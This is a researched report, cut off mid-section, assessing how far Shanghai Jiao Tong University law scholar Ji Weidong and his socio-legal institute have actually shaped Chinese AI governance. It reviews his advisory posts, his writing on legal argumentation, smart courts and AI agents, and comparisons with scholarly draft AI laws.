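# The influence of Ji Weidong and Shanghai Jiao Tong University's socio-legal institute on Chinese AI governance

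## Ji Weidong, the institute and the advisory posts

Ji Weidong (季卫东) is a Chinese sociologist of law at Shanghai Jiao Tong University (SJTU) and president of its China Institute for Socio-Legal Studies (中国法与社会研究院, "the institute"). Socio-legal studies examines how law works in society, as distinct from interpreting legal texts. Ji writes on AI in courts, AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools) and global AI governance. He also holds several advisory posts in bodies concerned with AI, and readers who see those titles could easily mistake him for one of the people who write China's AI rules.

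Whether Ji is influential depends on what counts as evidence. An advisory post shows that an organisation wanted his advice or his name, and a citation shows that someone read his work and thought it worth mentioning. Documented influence is a stricter standard. It requires an effect on a law, a draft or an official text that the public record ties to a named person or body. A scholar can hold many posts and be cited often without changing a rule. Others change rules while holding few posts and receiving few citations, because much advice to Chinese officials stays unpublished.

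Most of the facts about Ji's career come from Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Ji Weidong*, his English faculty profile. He earned his first law degree at Peking University in 1983, then a master's degree (1987) and a doctorate (1993) at Kyoto University. According to an older biography, Coursera's *JI Weidong 季 卫东*, he was born in Nanchang in 1957 and was first appointed at Kobe University in 1990. He became a full professor at Kobe in 1996 and stayed until 2008, when he became dean of SJTU's KoGuan School of Law, a post he held for ten years.

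Ji was early to the sociology of law in China and turned to AI late in his career. In his 1989 survey, *The Sociology of Law in China*, he traces the call for a Chinese sociology of law to a talk he gave at Peking University in May 1982, though he concedes that it drew little attention at the time. The author biography in his *Towards the Rule of Law in China* credits him with over 100 articles and nearly 20 authored and edited books, and lists his main subjects as constitutional law, judicial reform and the legal profession. His faculty profile lists thirteen books, and the first with AI in its title is an edited volume from 2020, when he was already past sixty.

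### The institute and the people around it

The institute grew out of a Law and Society Center that the law school opened in 2009. SJTU approved it as a university-level body in April 2019, according to a recruitment notice, China Institute for Socio-Legal Studies' *上海交通大学中国法与社会研究院高级职称人才招聘启事* (2019). The biography in Ji's book dates his presidency from 2018, so he may have led the preparations. The institute's stated purpose is to use empirical methods and cognitive science to study how order and institutions change in China, and how to govern a society that is enormous, networked, exposed to risk and driven by data. AI is one of many subjects at the institute, which used the notice to invite applications in computational law and in law and AI, as well as in game theory, legal culture and the social history of law. The institute also describes itself there as an academic body that works as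 a non-government think tank, and the Chinese text adds that it does so within appropriate limits.

The institute's best-known product abroad, the *Asian Journal of Law and Society*, is older than the institute. Cambridge University Press and the law school launched the journal in 2014, as Research Information's *Asian Journal of Law and Society* (2013) had announced, with Ji as founding editor-in-chief. In 2020 it ran a special issue on big data, AI and law. Ji's *Editorial* traces the issue to conference sessions that he and colleagues had organised in Oñati and Osaka the year before. The contributors came from Sweden, Japan and elsewhere, but SJTU supplied a good share of the papers, including Ji's own on judicial power. Editing a peer-reviewed English-language journal gives Ji standing among scholars, but it is less likely to give him influence with a Chinese ministry.

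The institute founded SJTU's Center for AI Governance and Law jointly with the university's Artificial Intelligence Institute, an engineering unit. The university's president handed Ji his letter of appointment as director on 10 July 2020, at a legal forum of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The university's account of the launch called the Center the first institution in China to focus on AI governance and related legal issues (Shanghai Jiao Tong University, 2020). That claim is hard to sustain, because Tianjin University had opened an institute for AI and the rule of law in April 2018 (Tianjin University, *TJU Establishes Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Rule of Law*). The launch account also lists several official bodies that supported the Center, including the national expert committee on AI governance, but gives no example of the Center advising the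 committee.

Several of Ji's colleagues also work on AI. Cheng Jinhua, a Yale-trained empirical lawyer, has been the institute's vice president since 2019, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Cheng Jinhua*. Cheng also directs a Center for Empirical Legal Studies that draws on both the law school and the institute. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *法律实证研究中心* lists the use of large language models in legal research among the center's research lines. Cheng also sits on the Shanghai committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Jinhua CHENG*. Members of this advisory assembly can put formal proposals to the city, which arguably gives Cheng more direct access to officials than any of Ji's listed posts.

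Zheng Ge, a law professor and core member of the AI Center, studies the legal regulation of algorithms and the use of AI to express law. Jin Yaohui, another core member, is chief engineer of the Artificial Intelligence Institute, which took part in state work on court technology before the Center existed. A 2019 East China Normal University notice for doctoral places, *科技部重点研发计划（司法专题任务）课题招聘启事*, lists the Artificial Intelligence Institute among the lead units of a Ministry of Science and Technology project to build decision support for the courts and test it there. The notice does not mention Ji or the socio-legal institute.

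### Who makes AI rules in China

At the top, the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass statutes, such as the data security and personal information laws of 2021. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations. Below it, ministries and agencies write the detailed rules, and the Cyberspace Administration of China has led on most of the AI-specific ones, including the 2023 measures on generative AI. The Supreme People's Court guides the lower courts and steers the "smart courts" programme, which brings digital systems and AI into filing, trial management and judging. Provinces and large cities can also legislate within national law. Shenzhen's legislature, for example, passed regulations on its AI industry in August 2022, translated by the Georgetown research centre CSET as *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen*.

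Scholars enter this system mostly by invitation, through expert meetings, commissioned studies and drafting groups, or by commenting on public drafts. Some work in-house, at research bodies that have a built-in client, which a university institute lacks. The Supreme People's Court has had its own research arm, the China Institute of Applied Jurisprudence, since 1991. Liu (2019), in *Knowing Chinese Courts through CIAJ*, describes it as a think tank that serves the Court directly.

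In October 2021 Shanghai's justice bureau published *关于建立上海市政府立法专家库的通知*, a notice that set up a pool of 30 experts to help with the city government's legislation. Members serve renewable three-year terms. They may comment on the yearly legislative plan, study difficult questions, propose changes to drafts and write drafts themselves. Three SJTU law professors, Shen Guoming, Ye Bifeng and Lin Yan, are on the list, but Ji is not.

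The law school has other formal channels to the city. Shanghai Jiao Tong University reports that it signed an agreement with the justice bureau for a government "legislation research base", as one of seven such partners. Peng Chengxin, then the dean, attended the ceremony. Elsewhere, the university credits Xu Xianghua, a specialist in legislation, with constantly advising the city's People's Congress. Neither account mentions Ji.

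### The posts

Ji's title that sounds closest to rule-making is consultant to the expert committee of Shanghai's national AI pilot zone. The Ministry of Science and Technology runs the pilot-zone scheme, under which cities try out AI applications and policies, and approved Shanghai's zone in 2019. Ji's role appears in the English profile and in its Chinese counterpart, Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *季卫东* (2021), which uses the term 顾问 (adviser). The committee is itself advisory. Neither version of the profile gives an appointing body, a date, a term or a duty, and no outside record of the appointment is known. The one sign of a working connection is that Ji thanked the committee for its support at the launch of the AI Center in July 2020. No public report, opinion or recommendation from the committee bears his name.

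Shanghai has several AI expert bodies with similar names, so the title is easy to misread. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization reported the founding of the city's AI industry security committee in *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Security Expert Advisory Committee was established* (2019). The city also has an AI strategy committee with much better access to senior officials. Li Qiang, then the city's Party secretary and later China's premier, addressed a meeting of strategy experts in August 2019, according to the commission's *Experts gave advice on accelerating the construction of artificial intelligence highlands* (2019). A vice mayor attended the committee's session in February 2022, as the commission reported in *The Special Meeting of Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Strategy Consulting Expert Committee* (2022). Ji's university does not claim that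 he sits on either committee.

His presidency of the sociology of law branch of the Shanghai Law Society, the city's official association of legal scholars and practitioners, is better documented, though only by SJTU and the institute. The branch, which an earlier English page calls the Shanghai Association of Law and Society, was founded in July 2014 with Ji as president. It is a learned society with no power over rules, but it does try to reach officials. According to SJTU, it co-hosted a national conference of about 200 scholars in July 2016, and at an evening session led by Ji the participants decided to write three policy proposals for the state authorities, on the civil code, judicial reform and grassroots order. None concerned AI, and there is no record of what became of them.

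The third post, chair of the computational law body of the China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional association of computer scientists, appears only in the university's profile. The profile includes neither a date for the post nor a description of the body's work. Computational law covers legal reasoning by machine and the analysis of legal data, so the post fits Ji's recent books. The federation can bring engineers and lawyers together, but it cannot make law, and no known draft or standard from this body carries Ji's name.

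A source outside SJTU confirms the fourth post. United Nations University (UNU), the UN's research and training institution, calls Ji co-chair of the board of its Global AI Network in *Why AI Governance is a Marathon* (2026), a blog post about one of his keynotes. UNU launched the network at a conference in Macau in 2024 to promote cooperation on responsible AI among governments, companies and universities. UNU does not give the date of Ji's appointment or describe the board's powers. The only clear product of the position is the blog post, which opened a series by network members and carries the usual disclaimer that publication implies no endorsement by the UN or UNU. The co-chairmanship gives Ji an international platform but no formal role in Chinese rule-making.

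The profile also lists other positions, including membership of the China Digital Economy 50 Forum and an executive seat in the Chinese Judicial Research Society, again without dates or duties. Ji's older Shanghai appointments were more concrete. His Coursera biography lists him on the city's administrative reconsideration committee, which deals with complaints against government decisions, and on the Shanghai Arbitration Commission. Both bodies handle disputes under existing rules, and Ji was appointed to them before he began working on AI.

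### Shanghai's 2022 AI regulations

If Ji's Shanghai posts had influenced a legal text, it would most likely be the city's AI regulations. The municipal legislature adopted them on 22 September 2022, with effect from 1 October, and Xinhua's *Shanghai municipal legislature rolls out regulation to promote AI industry development* (2022) called them China's first at provincial level. The official English text is Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Most of its 72 articles deal with industrial policy, including computing power, chips, data, finance and recruitment, and seven make up the chapter on governance and security.

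Article 65 grades AI products and services by risk. High-risk ones go on a list and must pass a compliance review under the principles of necessity, legitimacy and controllability. For low- and medium-risk ones, providers disclose first and the authorities exercise control afterwards, so that trial use can start sooner. The city government sets the procedures. Officials must also explore regulatory sandboxes, where firms test products under supervision, and may list minor offences that will carry no penalty.

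Article 66 creates an expert committee on ethics to draft guidelines, assess risks in areas such as health and public safety, and advise government departments. Article 67 bans, among other things, products that endanger state security, infringe on privacy or discriminate by race, sex, age or belief, as well as algorithmic price discrimination. Article 7 requires the city to set up an AI strategy advisory committee for general expert advice, with members from universities, research institutes and companies. CSET's *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022) gives this committee's Chinese name, which matches that of the strategy committee that had met that February. The legislature thus seems to have given a legal basis to an existing body, which is different from the pilot-zone committee that Ji advises.

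No known public record shows that Ji or the institute took part in the drafting. The regulations list no experts, as is normal for legislation, so the omission of Ji and the institute proves little. The legislature invited comments on a draft, apparently the one described in MLex's *China's Shanghai issues draft measures for public consultation to boost AI industry*, and anyone at SJTU could have submitted some. Ji's absence from the justice bureau's expert pool, then in its first term, does not rule out his involvement either, because the pool serves the government's drafting and not the legislature's.

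The content is no stronger evidence of Ji's influence. Risk tiers and ethics committees were common ideas by 2022, and the European Commission had proposed a risk-based AI law the year before. A resemblance to something Ji had written would therefore not show where Shanghai's drafters got the idea. Article 63 is the closest to his own subject. It promotes AI in the justice system for tasks such as evidence collection, case analysis and reading legal documents. Ji had warned in 2020 against letting AI go beyond an auxiliary role in trials. The article contains no such warning, but the tasks it lists are auxiliary, which is consistent with his view but does not show that he influenced the article.

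Ji's advisory title shows that someone in the pilot zone thought his name useful, and it probably gave him access to officials that most law professors lack. It doesn't show whether he attended a meeting, what he said there or whether a drafter acted on it. An official explanation of the draft that credited a submission from the institute would document influence, as would a list of the drafting group that included Ji or minutes that tied a change in wording to his advice.

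## What Ji has argued about AI and who has taken it up in China

Ji wrote about computers in court long before he held any AI post. In 2006 and 2007 he published two pieces on sentencing software used by courts in Shandong, and in 2018 he turned to AI and judicial power in general. His most developed theory is in *人工智能时代的法律议论* ("Legal argumentation in the age of AI"; Ji 2019), an article in the Chinese law journal *Faxue Yanjiu* about what happens to legal reasoning when software takes over part of it.

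### Legal argumentation and how to compute it

Ji distinguishes legal interpretation from legal argumentation (法律议论), his term for the reasoned exchange that produces and justifies a legal decision. Interpretation in its classic form is a syllogism in which the rule is the major premise, the facts are the minor premise, and the judgment is the conclusion. A computer can do this easily. Argumentation begins where the rule allows more than one answer. The parties make claims, object and give reasons, and a decision counts as justified once no one has any objections left.

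Ji grants that AI can make judgments more consistent across similar cases and easier to predict. But he worries that software fixes in advance which questions and models matter, leaving the parties less to argue about and the judge less to decide. Statistical learning can correct an outlier in one case while repeating a bias that runs through all of them, and Ji thought the quality of Chinese court data was poor. He also sees a paradox in courts adopting an algorithm to remove the judge's subjectivity, because its verdicts may be just as arbitrary if nobody can see how it works.

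Some of Ji's technical reasons are now outdated. In 2019 he held that machines lacked common sense and could not connect symbols to meanings, so they could do only simple, single-step legal tasks. Chen Bing and Xu Qidi of Nankai University note in *人工智能司法应用须守住人本底线* (2026) that ChatGPT has since passed the American bar exam and a Chinese legal model has passed China's national qualification exam. But the worry about argument still applies, because a losing party can reasonably ask for a hearing even when the machine is good at law.

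Ji wants lawyers to organise their knowledge so that software can represent both syllogisms and arguments, and he proposes several steps for doing this.

Ji's proposal starts with a protocol for exchanging arguments. It adapts the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme, in which each step of an argument has a claim, facts, grounds, proof and possible rebuttals. Software would record moves such as conceding a point, citing a rule or withdrawing a claim.

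Lawyers then compile a catalogue of topics, the stock arguments they use in hard cases. Ji bases this on a list of 64 by the German jurist Gerhard Struck, with entries such as "hear the other side" and "doubt favours the accused". Because topics conflict, the catalogue needs meta-rules to decide between them. One meta-rule covers the rule against contradicting your own earlier statements. The judge should forbid a contradiction if allowing it would hurt the person who relied on the earlier statement more than forbidding it would hurt the speaker.

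Ji next discusses value functions, which he takes from the Japanese scholar Hirata Hayato. Hirata treats a legal value judgment as a function of two variables, the lawyer and the legal environment. In a civil trial, the function uses four operators: fairness, impartiality, speed and economy. Each operator scores the case by its own standard, and the software combines the scores, using an order of priority when they conflict. It then looks for the outcome with the highest value.

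The combination requires weights, which Ji calculates with a method borrowed from the study of social networks. He draws the topics as points and links those that bear on each other. A topic's first weight is its number of links. In the next round, each topic receives the sum of its neighbours' weights, so a link to a well-connected topic counts for more. If *R* is the matrix of links and *P*₁ the vector of first weights, then *P*₂ = *R* × *P*₁, and the calculation repeats until the proportions between the weights settle.

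An invented example (not Ji's) shows how the parts might fit together. A contract sets a penalty of 5,000 yuan if a shop pays its supplier late. The supplier tells the shop that it may pay a month late, so the shop turns down a bank loan, which costs it 20,000 yuan. The supplier then demands the penalty anyway. Suppose the catalogue offers four relevant topics, with the ban on self-contradiction linked to the other three, and reliance and proportion also linked to each other.

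| Topic | Links | Settled weight | Side it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may contradict their own statements | 3 | 1.00 | Shop |
| Reliance deserves protection | 2 | 0.85 | Shop |
| Results should be proportionate | 2 | 0.85 | Shop |
| Declared terms prevail over wishes | 1 | 0.46 | Supplier |

If fairness is the only operator, the shop wins by 2.70 to 0.46. The meta-rule gives the same result, since 20,000 is more than 5,000. Suppose a lawyer then finds in the file that the bank had already refused the loan. The shop would have paid late in any case, so its reliance caused it no loss and the meta-rule favours the supplier. But even without the reliance topic, the weights still favour the shop by 1.85 to 0.46, because they reflect how the topics connect in general and don't account for this bank's refusal. Ji's last step, supervision by legal experts, is meant to catch errors like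 this one.

Ji's scheme is a research programme assembled from other people's methods, and he reports no working system or trial. His demonstration, which uses six unnamed topics, mistakenly ranks the best-connected topic third with a score of 0.89. That score comes from the second round, but the repeated calculation settles into a three-way tie at 1.00. A deeper problem is that Ji suggests setting the weights by counting how often principles appear in judgments, the mass media and online opinion. This would favour whatever courts and the public already say, which is close to the entrenched bias he set out to prevent.

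Yu Chengfeng's *法律人工智能新范式* (2024) distinguishes between legal AI that reasons from rules and legal AI that learns from data. Ji's approach, with its catalogue and meta-rules, is mostly rule-based, although he expected deep learning to help. Large language models instead learned to produce legal arguments from text, without anyone first compiling a catalogue.

### What smart courts do to a trial

Ji's companion piece, *The Change of Judicial Power in China* (2021), is about power in the courtroom. It appeared in the institute's English-language journal and shares its title with his 2018 Chinese article. Most of its examples date from 2017 or earlier.

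Ji starts with the Zichuan District Court in Shandong, which used software to calculate criminal sentences. The court's president defended it by saying that rural judges often lacked training and abused their discretion. Ji accepts that corruption and erratic sentencing had shaken public trust, and he supports software that saves judges time searching and keeps them from overlooking things. But he objects to requiring judges to base their decisions on it, because the program can match facts to rules but cannot rank conflicting rules or take in local circumstances. Much of Chinese statute law also depends on undefined words such as "reasonable".

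By 2017 the smart courts programme had gone well beyond sentencing. A Shanghai court's system had 35 subsystems, and Beijing's high court had launched a "robot judge". Ji describes courts that resemble workshops, where judges work as if on an assembly line and a judge and a computer engineer may jointly produce a verdict.

Ji argues that a judge with too many cases and a fixed deadline will come to rely on a machine-drafted judgment, even though it is officially only a reference text. It then becomes unclear who is responsible for the judgment, because the judge can blame the software and the software company has none of a judge's duties. Ji also calls big data and AI the "guillotine" of court debate, because oral argument loses its purpose if the draft exists before the parties speak. In his view, appeal also loses much of its meaning if an algorithm governs the result.

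Ji cites some evidence for his concern about data. In a 2015 survey by Shanghai's First Intermediate Court, 61.59% of judges said case information was not entered accurately enough. His other claims are mostly predictions. He does not show that judges copied machine drafts or that appeals changed. Comparing courts with and without the software would have tested both claims.

Ji reports that everyone at a 2017 discussion at Microsoft's headquarters agreed that automatically generated judgments were impossible in the foreseeable future. That forecast has not held up well, since Chen and Xu now describe the drafting of documents in simple cases as highly automated. This automation makes Ji's institutional argument more pressing, because judges are more likely to sign a draft unread when it is good. He proposed using the pending revision of the laws on courts and judges to define who decides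 a case and to set out the duties of judicial assistants and outside data firms.

### The turn to agents and superintelligence

In *加速主義* ("Accelerationism"), an essay that grew out of a forum at the University of Hong Kong in October 2025, Ji (2026) traces the idea that society should speed up technological change even if existing institutions break. He follows it from the British philosopher Nick Land to the American blogger Curtis Yarvin and the investor Peter Thiel, and then to Washington. Ji suggests that this thinking, combined with the power of the technology companies, amounts to a "Washington Consensus 2.0".

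The evidence for that path is uneven. Vice President J. D. Vance has publicly said he admires Yarvin's and Thiel's ideas, which is a real link. But Ji infers influence from resemblance when he says that the House's 2025 vote to block state AI regulation for ten years and the White House's AI Action Plan "more or less" reflected the movement. Industry lobbying and competition with China could explain the same policies. In a note, he concedes that the mood had begun to shift in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos model was so good at finding software flaws that US agencies started to intervene. The essay is about American politics and does not propose a programme for China.

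Ji (2026) does make a proposal for China in *智能体治理的复杂性与法律驾驭* ("The complexity of governing agents and how law can steer it"), a *Caixin* essay of 15 June 2026 that calls for dedicated legislation on AI agents. Ji describes an agent as remembering, choosing its own tools and learning from its errors, which turns it from a passive tool into an acting subject. When many agents work together, their interactions can produce behaviour that nobody could have predicted from any one of them. He therefore treats agents as a separate problem, because a law that checks each product before release could miss what happens when the products interact.

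The main source for Ji's international argument is United Nations University's account of his keynote at Tech Week Shanghai, so the wording may not be his own. The central idea is goal alignment, which means making AI predictable, auditable and controllable without first requiring agreement on universal values. He argues that moral and political traditions differ too much for one global code, and that trying to impose one would cause conflict between states.

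He divides the work among governments, companies and international organisations. Governments would set the legal minimum, including safety thresholds for data that crosses borders, and would build test environments with companies. Companies would apply the rules through engineering and internal audits, using shared technical standards such as those of ISO and the American standards agency NIST. International organisations would bring standards closer together and arrange certification that several countries accept.

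Goal alignment is attractive because rival governments can more easily agree on an audit format than on a theory of justice. But it mostly postpones the argument about values, because someone still has to decide how much risk a safety threshold allows and who gets to control a "controllable" system. Ji wrote in 2019, following the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, that legal thinking makes no sense without value judgments. That view is compatible with goal alignment if goal alignment is only a minimum on which states can agree while each settles the harder questions about values domestically.

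In the court papers, Ji worried that judges would defer to software. He has since turned to the danger of software that acts on its own. His proposed remedies have also changed, from protecting argument inside a trial to passing statutes and agreeing on standards between countries. In both periods he has favored procedure, asking whether people can inspect and contest what a machine does and giving much less attention to which values it should hold.

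### The reception among Chinese legal scholars

Liu Yanhong (2019), a criminal lawyer at Southeast University, attacked the whole field of AI legal research in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A critique of anti-intellectualism in AI legal research"). She accused her colleagues of labelling ordinary machines as AI, inventing false problems and offering policy advice in place of legal doctrine. She cited scholars who had classed thefts from cash machines as AI crime, although China's first cash machine dates from 1987. Others had debated the legal personality of Sophia, a talking robot to which Saudi Arabia had granted citizenship in what she considered a publicity stunt. She argued that AI posed no challenge to basic legal theory and that lawyers only had to apply existing doctrine to new situations.

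She doesn't name Ji or cite him in any of her 23 notes, even though he had an article on AI policy in the same issue of the journal and both held major state research grants with the same title, on big data and the modernisation of trials. She mainly criticises scholars who want to punish robots or give them rights, and neither of Ji's court papers proposes either.

Part of Liu Yanhong's criticism still applies to Ji. His article on judicial power opens with a genetically modified rabbit and the claim that AI will soon "play the role of God", the kind of scene-setting she was mocking. It also treats sentencing tables, court websites and telephone hotlines as part of the same development as AI, whereas Liu thought the court technology of the day was largely a convenience, no more revolutionary than a clerk's move from handwriting to typing.

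Ji's work contains a good reply, which is that the label matters little if a simple program can shift a decision from a judge to an engineer. Chinese courts were using such programs by 2006. Liu Yanhong partly accepts this, since she too warns that developers could write their biases and commercial interests into judicial software. Ji's 2019 article also discusses doctrine, and its longest worked case concerns good faith in civil law. Liu's charge that lawyers were legislating for science fiction is also weaker now. A photograph beside Ji's *Caixin* essay shows engineers in Hangzhou installing a free AI agent for members of the public in May 2026. Liu could still raise a serious objection to Ji's proposed statute, that an agent's mistakes are a matter for ordinary liability law.

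Ma Changshan of East China University of Political Science and Law is closer to Ji in subject. In *司法人工智能的重塑效应及其限度* ("How judicial AI reshapes the courts, and its limits") (2020), he is more hopeful than Ji about what the technology can do. He thinks online hearings and traceable decisions can bring "visual justice", in which ordinary people see how a court works. He also describes a Shanghai sentencing model for theft, trained on 300,000 cases, as a way to pool the wisdom of many judges and cancel out their individual quirks, whereas Ji likens this kind of judging to an assembly line.

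Yet Ma also concludes that AI should remain an assistant, and one of his arguments improves on Ji's. If every level of court uses the same algorithm, an appeal will return the same answer, and if each level uses its own, nobody can guarantee that the algorithms are equally good. Ma doubts that anyone can compute justice, because its values have no fixed ranking. This is a direct problem for Ji's value weights, though Ma doesn't present it as one. His article appeared in *Faxue Yanjiu* less than a year after Ji's, and none of its 97 notes cites Ji.

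The legal theorist Lei Lei takes up the question in light of language models. *Is There Still Room for the Application of Legal Methodology* (Lei 2025) argues that a system that predicts a judgment from past judgments is not judging, because judging means giving reasons. Lei also thinks algorithms cannot replace creative interpretation or fill real gaps in the law, though he wants algorithms and legal methods to strengthen each other. Ji would agree with nearly all of this. But the view that law is a practice of giving reasons is standard in legal theory, so Lei could have reached his position without reading Ji.

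Two articles that don't cite Ji are too small a sample to show that Chinese scholars ignore him. A citation count from CNKI, the main Chinese journal database, would be a better test of his readership. The missing citations are still striking, because Liu Yanhong and Ma were writing on related questions in journals that had just published him.

### The official texts

The closest official match to Ji's views is the Supreme People's Court's December 2022 opinion on the use of AI in the courts. Chen and Xu explain that, under this opinion, AI output may serve only as a reference, and judges make the decision and bear the responsibility. The court's president, Zhang Jun, delivered its annual work report on 9 March 2026, and according to Chen and Xu the report repeated that AI is there to assist and that only judges can be responsible.

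Ji had said much the same years earlier, so he could have influenced the rule, but others had said it too. Ma observed in 2020 that most countries already treated algorithms as aids to the judge, and a court has its own reasons to keep judges in charge. Chen and Xu discuss the rule without mentioning Ji, and no known official text credits him or the institute with it. The rule also doesn't resolve his main worry, because a judge can formally comply by signing every draft unread. Chen and Xu therefore insist that judges must be able to understand and reject the system's suggestions.

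The court's opinion of 7 September 2026 instead sets out how judges should decide disputes that AI causes. Its 24 articles cover problems such as deepfakes, algorithmic price discrimination and self-driving car accidents, as Lv (2026) reported in *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance*. Sun Haoliang (2026), in *规则转译* ("Translating rules"), explains that the court adapted existing law rather than building a new system. Fault remains the usual basis of liability. When a model generates unlawful content, the victim no longer has to supply a web address, and the provider may have to block the prompts that produce it. The court left the hardest copyright questions open, including whether training on protected works is infringement, according to MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026).

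This approach is closer to Liu Yanhong's than to Ji's because it applies old doctrine to new situations. Some of the procedure would suit Ji, especially the rule that lets a court presume against a party that withholds its electronic data without good reason. But his writings of May and June 2026 cannot have started the project, because Cao (2026) reported in *China's supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes* that the court was already drafting by 20 April.

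Ji's *Caixin* essay on agents also came too late to have shaped the joint opinions on agents from the Cyberspace Administration and two other central bodies. They had issued the opinions by 8 May 2026, more than five weeks before the essay appeared, though Ji may have advised someone in private beforehand. The University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) summarises the opinions, which set priorities for 19 areas of use, including the judiciary, and encourage mandatory national standards for particular sectors. They don't provide the statute that Ji calls for in his essay.

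Even the scholars who spoke alongside him in Hong Kong disagree about whether China should have such a law. *中國人工智能立法* (2026) ("AI legislation in China"), an essay from the same forum, warns against early, strict and comprehensive regulation driven by anxiety about risk, and asks lawmakers to distinguish between kinds of AI and the settings where people use them. A narrow law on agents might satisfy that test if its drafters could define an agent without also covering ordinary software. According to Sun, China still had no dedicated AI law at the end of September 2026.

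## How his work compares with other Chinese AI governance centres

By the time Ji called for a law on AI agents, other Chinese scholars had already published complete draft AI laws. Others advise ministries or test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Comparing the institute with these groups shows how much of its thin record is normal for a Chinese academic body. This section compares what each group produces, what official channel it has and whether anyone can trace a result to it.

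### Two laws written by scholars

China's State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards an AI law, a few months after ChatGPT caught the public's attention, as Graham Webster and colleagues recount in DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). That August, a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state academy, published its own draft, which it called a "model law" and which has no legal force. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, arranged the English text, published as DigiChina's *Translation* (2023).

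The Model AI Law would require developers to get a permit only for activities on a "negative list." Webster and colleagues explain that a new National AI Office would keep regulation from being divided among agencies. The draft also requires human control, and it requires developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build) to report on their social responsibility.

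A small company can quickly see from a list like this whether it needs permission. But the drafters have to know in advance which activities are dangerous. Ji worries about AI agents that do harm only in combination, and each of those agents could stay off the list.

Zhou Hui of the CASS Law Institute argued for a lead regulator and a negative list in a December 2024 lecture hosted by Nanchang University, which reported it in *人工智能立法：全球治理与中国方案* (2025). He complained that ethics review was too abstract and varied from case to case, that leading companies got too little practical guidance, and that the experts involved were not representative or neutral enough. He wanted general rules instead. Ji starts from a different concern, having spent much of his career defending argument about the individual case.

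Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) published the rival Scholars' Draft in March 2024 as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. Article 24 would let developers train models on copyrighted material without permission or payment if the use differs from the work's original purpose and does not unreasonably harm the owner. Developers would have to label the source clearly. The scholars thus proposed a detailed rule two and a half years before the Supreme People's Court left the question open.

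Article 35 is closer to Ji's interests. It would let anyone whose rights an AI product may significantly affect demand an explanation, reject a decision made by AI alone and have the provider redo it with human participation. But China's 2021 personal information law already contained similar rights to an explanation and to refuse automated decisions, so the drafters did not need Ji for the idea.

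Zhang and colleagues list all seven members of the drafting group, and neither Ji nor anyone else from SJTU is among them. Six work at universities. The seventh, Cheng Ying, links the group to government as an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry. One drafter, Han Xuzhi, works in Shanghai at East China University of Political Science and Law, which is also Ma Changshan's university. That university's digital law institute released the text.

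It is less certain that Ji and SJTU had no part in drafting the Model AI Law. No known source connects them with the CASS group, but a full list of drafters without their names would be stronger evidence.

The two camps do work together. Six of the seven scholars who wrote the Scholars' Draft joined Zhou Hui and a Beihang University scholar in a 2024 symposium, Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("An AI law: necessity and feasibility"). None of the eight contributors came from SJTU. The journal's editors wrote that drafts like those from the two camps had made support for faster AI legislation mainstream among academics, but that the legislation's goals and specific rules remained contested.

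### Where national legislation stood in late 2026

These drafts are the clearest route from legal scholarship to legislation in this field, because a ministry official can copy an article from a draft statute far more easily than write one based on an essay. Neither draft has become law yet.

In March 2026 Zhao Leji, chairman of the National People's Congress Standing Committee, said the legislature would step up research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). In May the State Council's annual plan called for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).

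The Standing Committee's own plan, released on 11 May, was more cautious. It called for the responsible bodies to proceed with research and drafting but set no date for deliberation, according to Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法* (2026). In July, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up work on the AI law, as TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026) reported. It made a similar promise on 3 November. China still had no dedicated national AI law then, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

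Meanwhile, China is adding AI rules to other laws. A revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that went to the Standing Committee in August has a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). On 6 November the committee ratified the agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported. China did not yet have a general AI law at that point.

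Even within the CASS Law Institute, scholars disagree about when China should write a unified AI law. Zhi Zhenfeng, a research fellow there, told Legal Daily that China should keep making rules for particular sectors and write a unified law once conditions are ripe, because a general law written too early could end up as a set of vague principles. His colleague Wang Yi argues for a dedicated law with trust as its central purpose in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (Wang 2026). Wang thinks that lawmakers who merely trade off safety, efficiency and innovation will never resolve the conflict between them.

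Official practice so far looks more like Zhi's advice than Wang's. But Zhi was partly describing what the government already did, so the match is weak evidence of influence. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) covers another indication of official thinking, an article by Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the legislature's legal research office. He based the article on a 2024 speech, so at least part of the official approach predates this year's promises.

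No official draft of the AI law is known to be public, so nobody can yet compare its articles with those of the two scholarly texts. The influence of both groups therefore remains a reasonable guess.

### Xue Lan's committee and the frontier safety network

The influence of Xue Lan of Tsinghua University is much better documented than Ji's. Xue leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which advises on domestic policy and studies how other countries govern AI. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes him as an important outside adviser to the State Council. He also chaired the national expert committee on AI governance, which advised the Ministry of Science and Technology.

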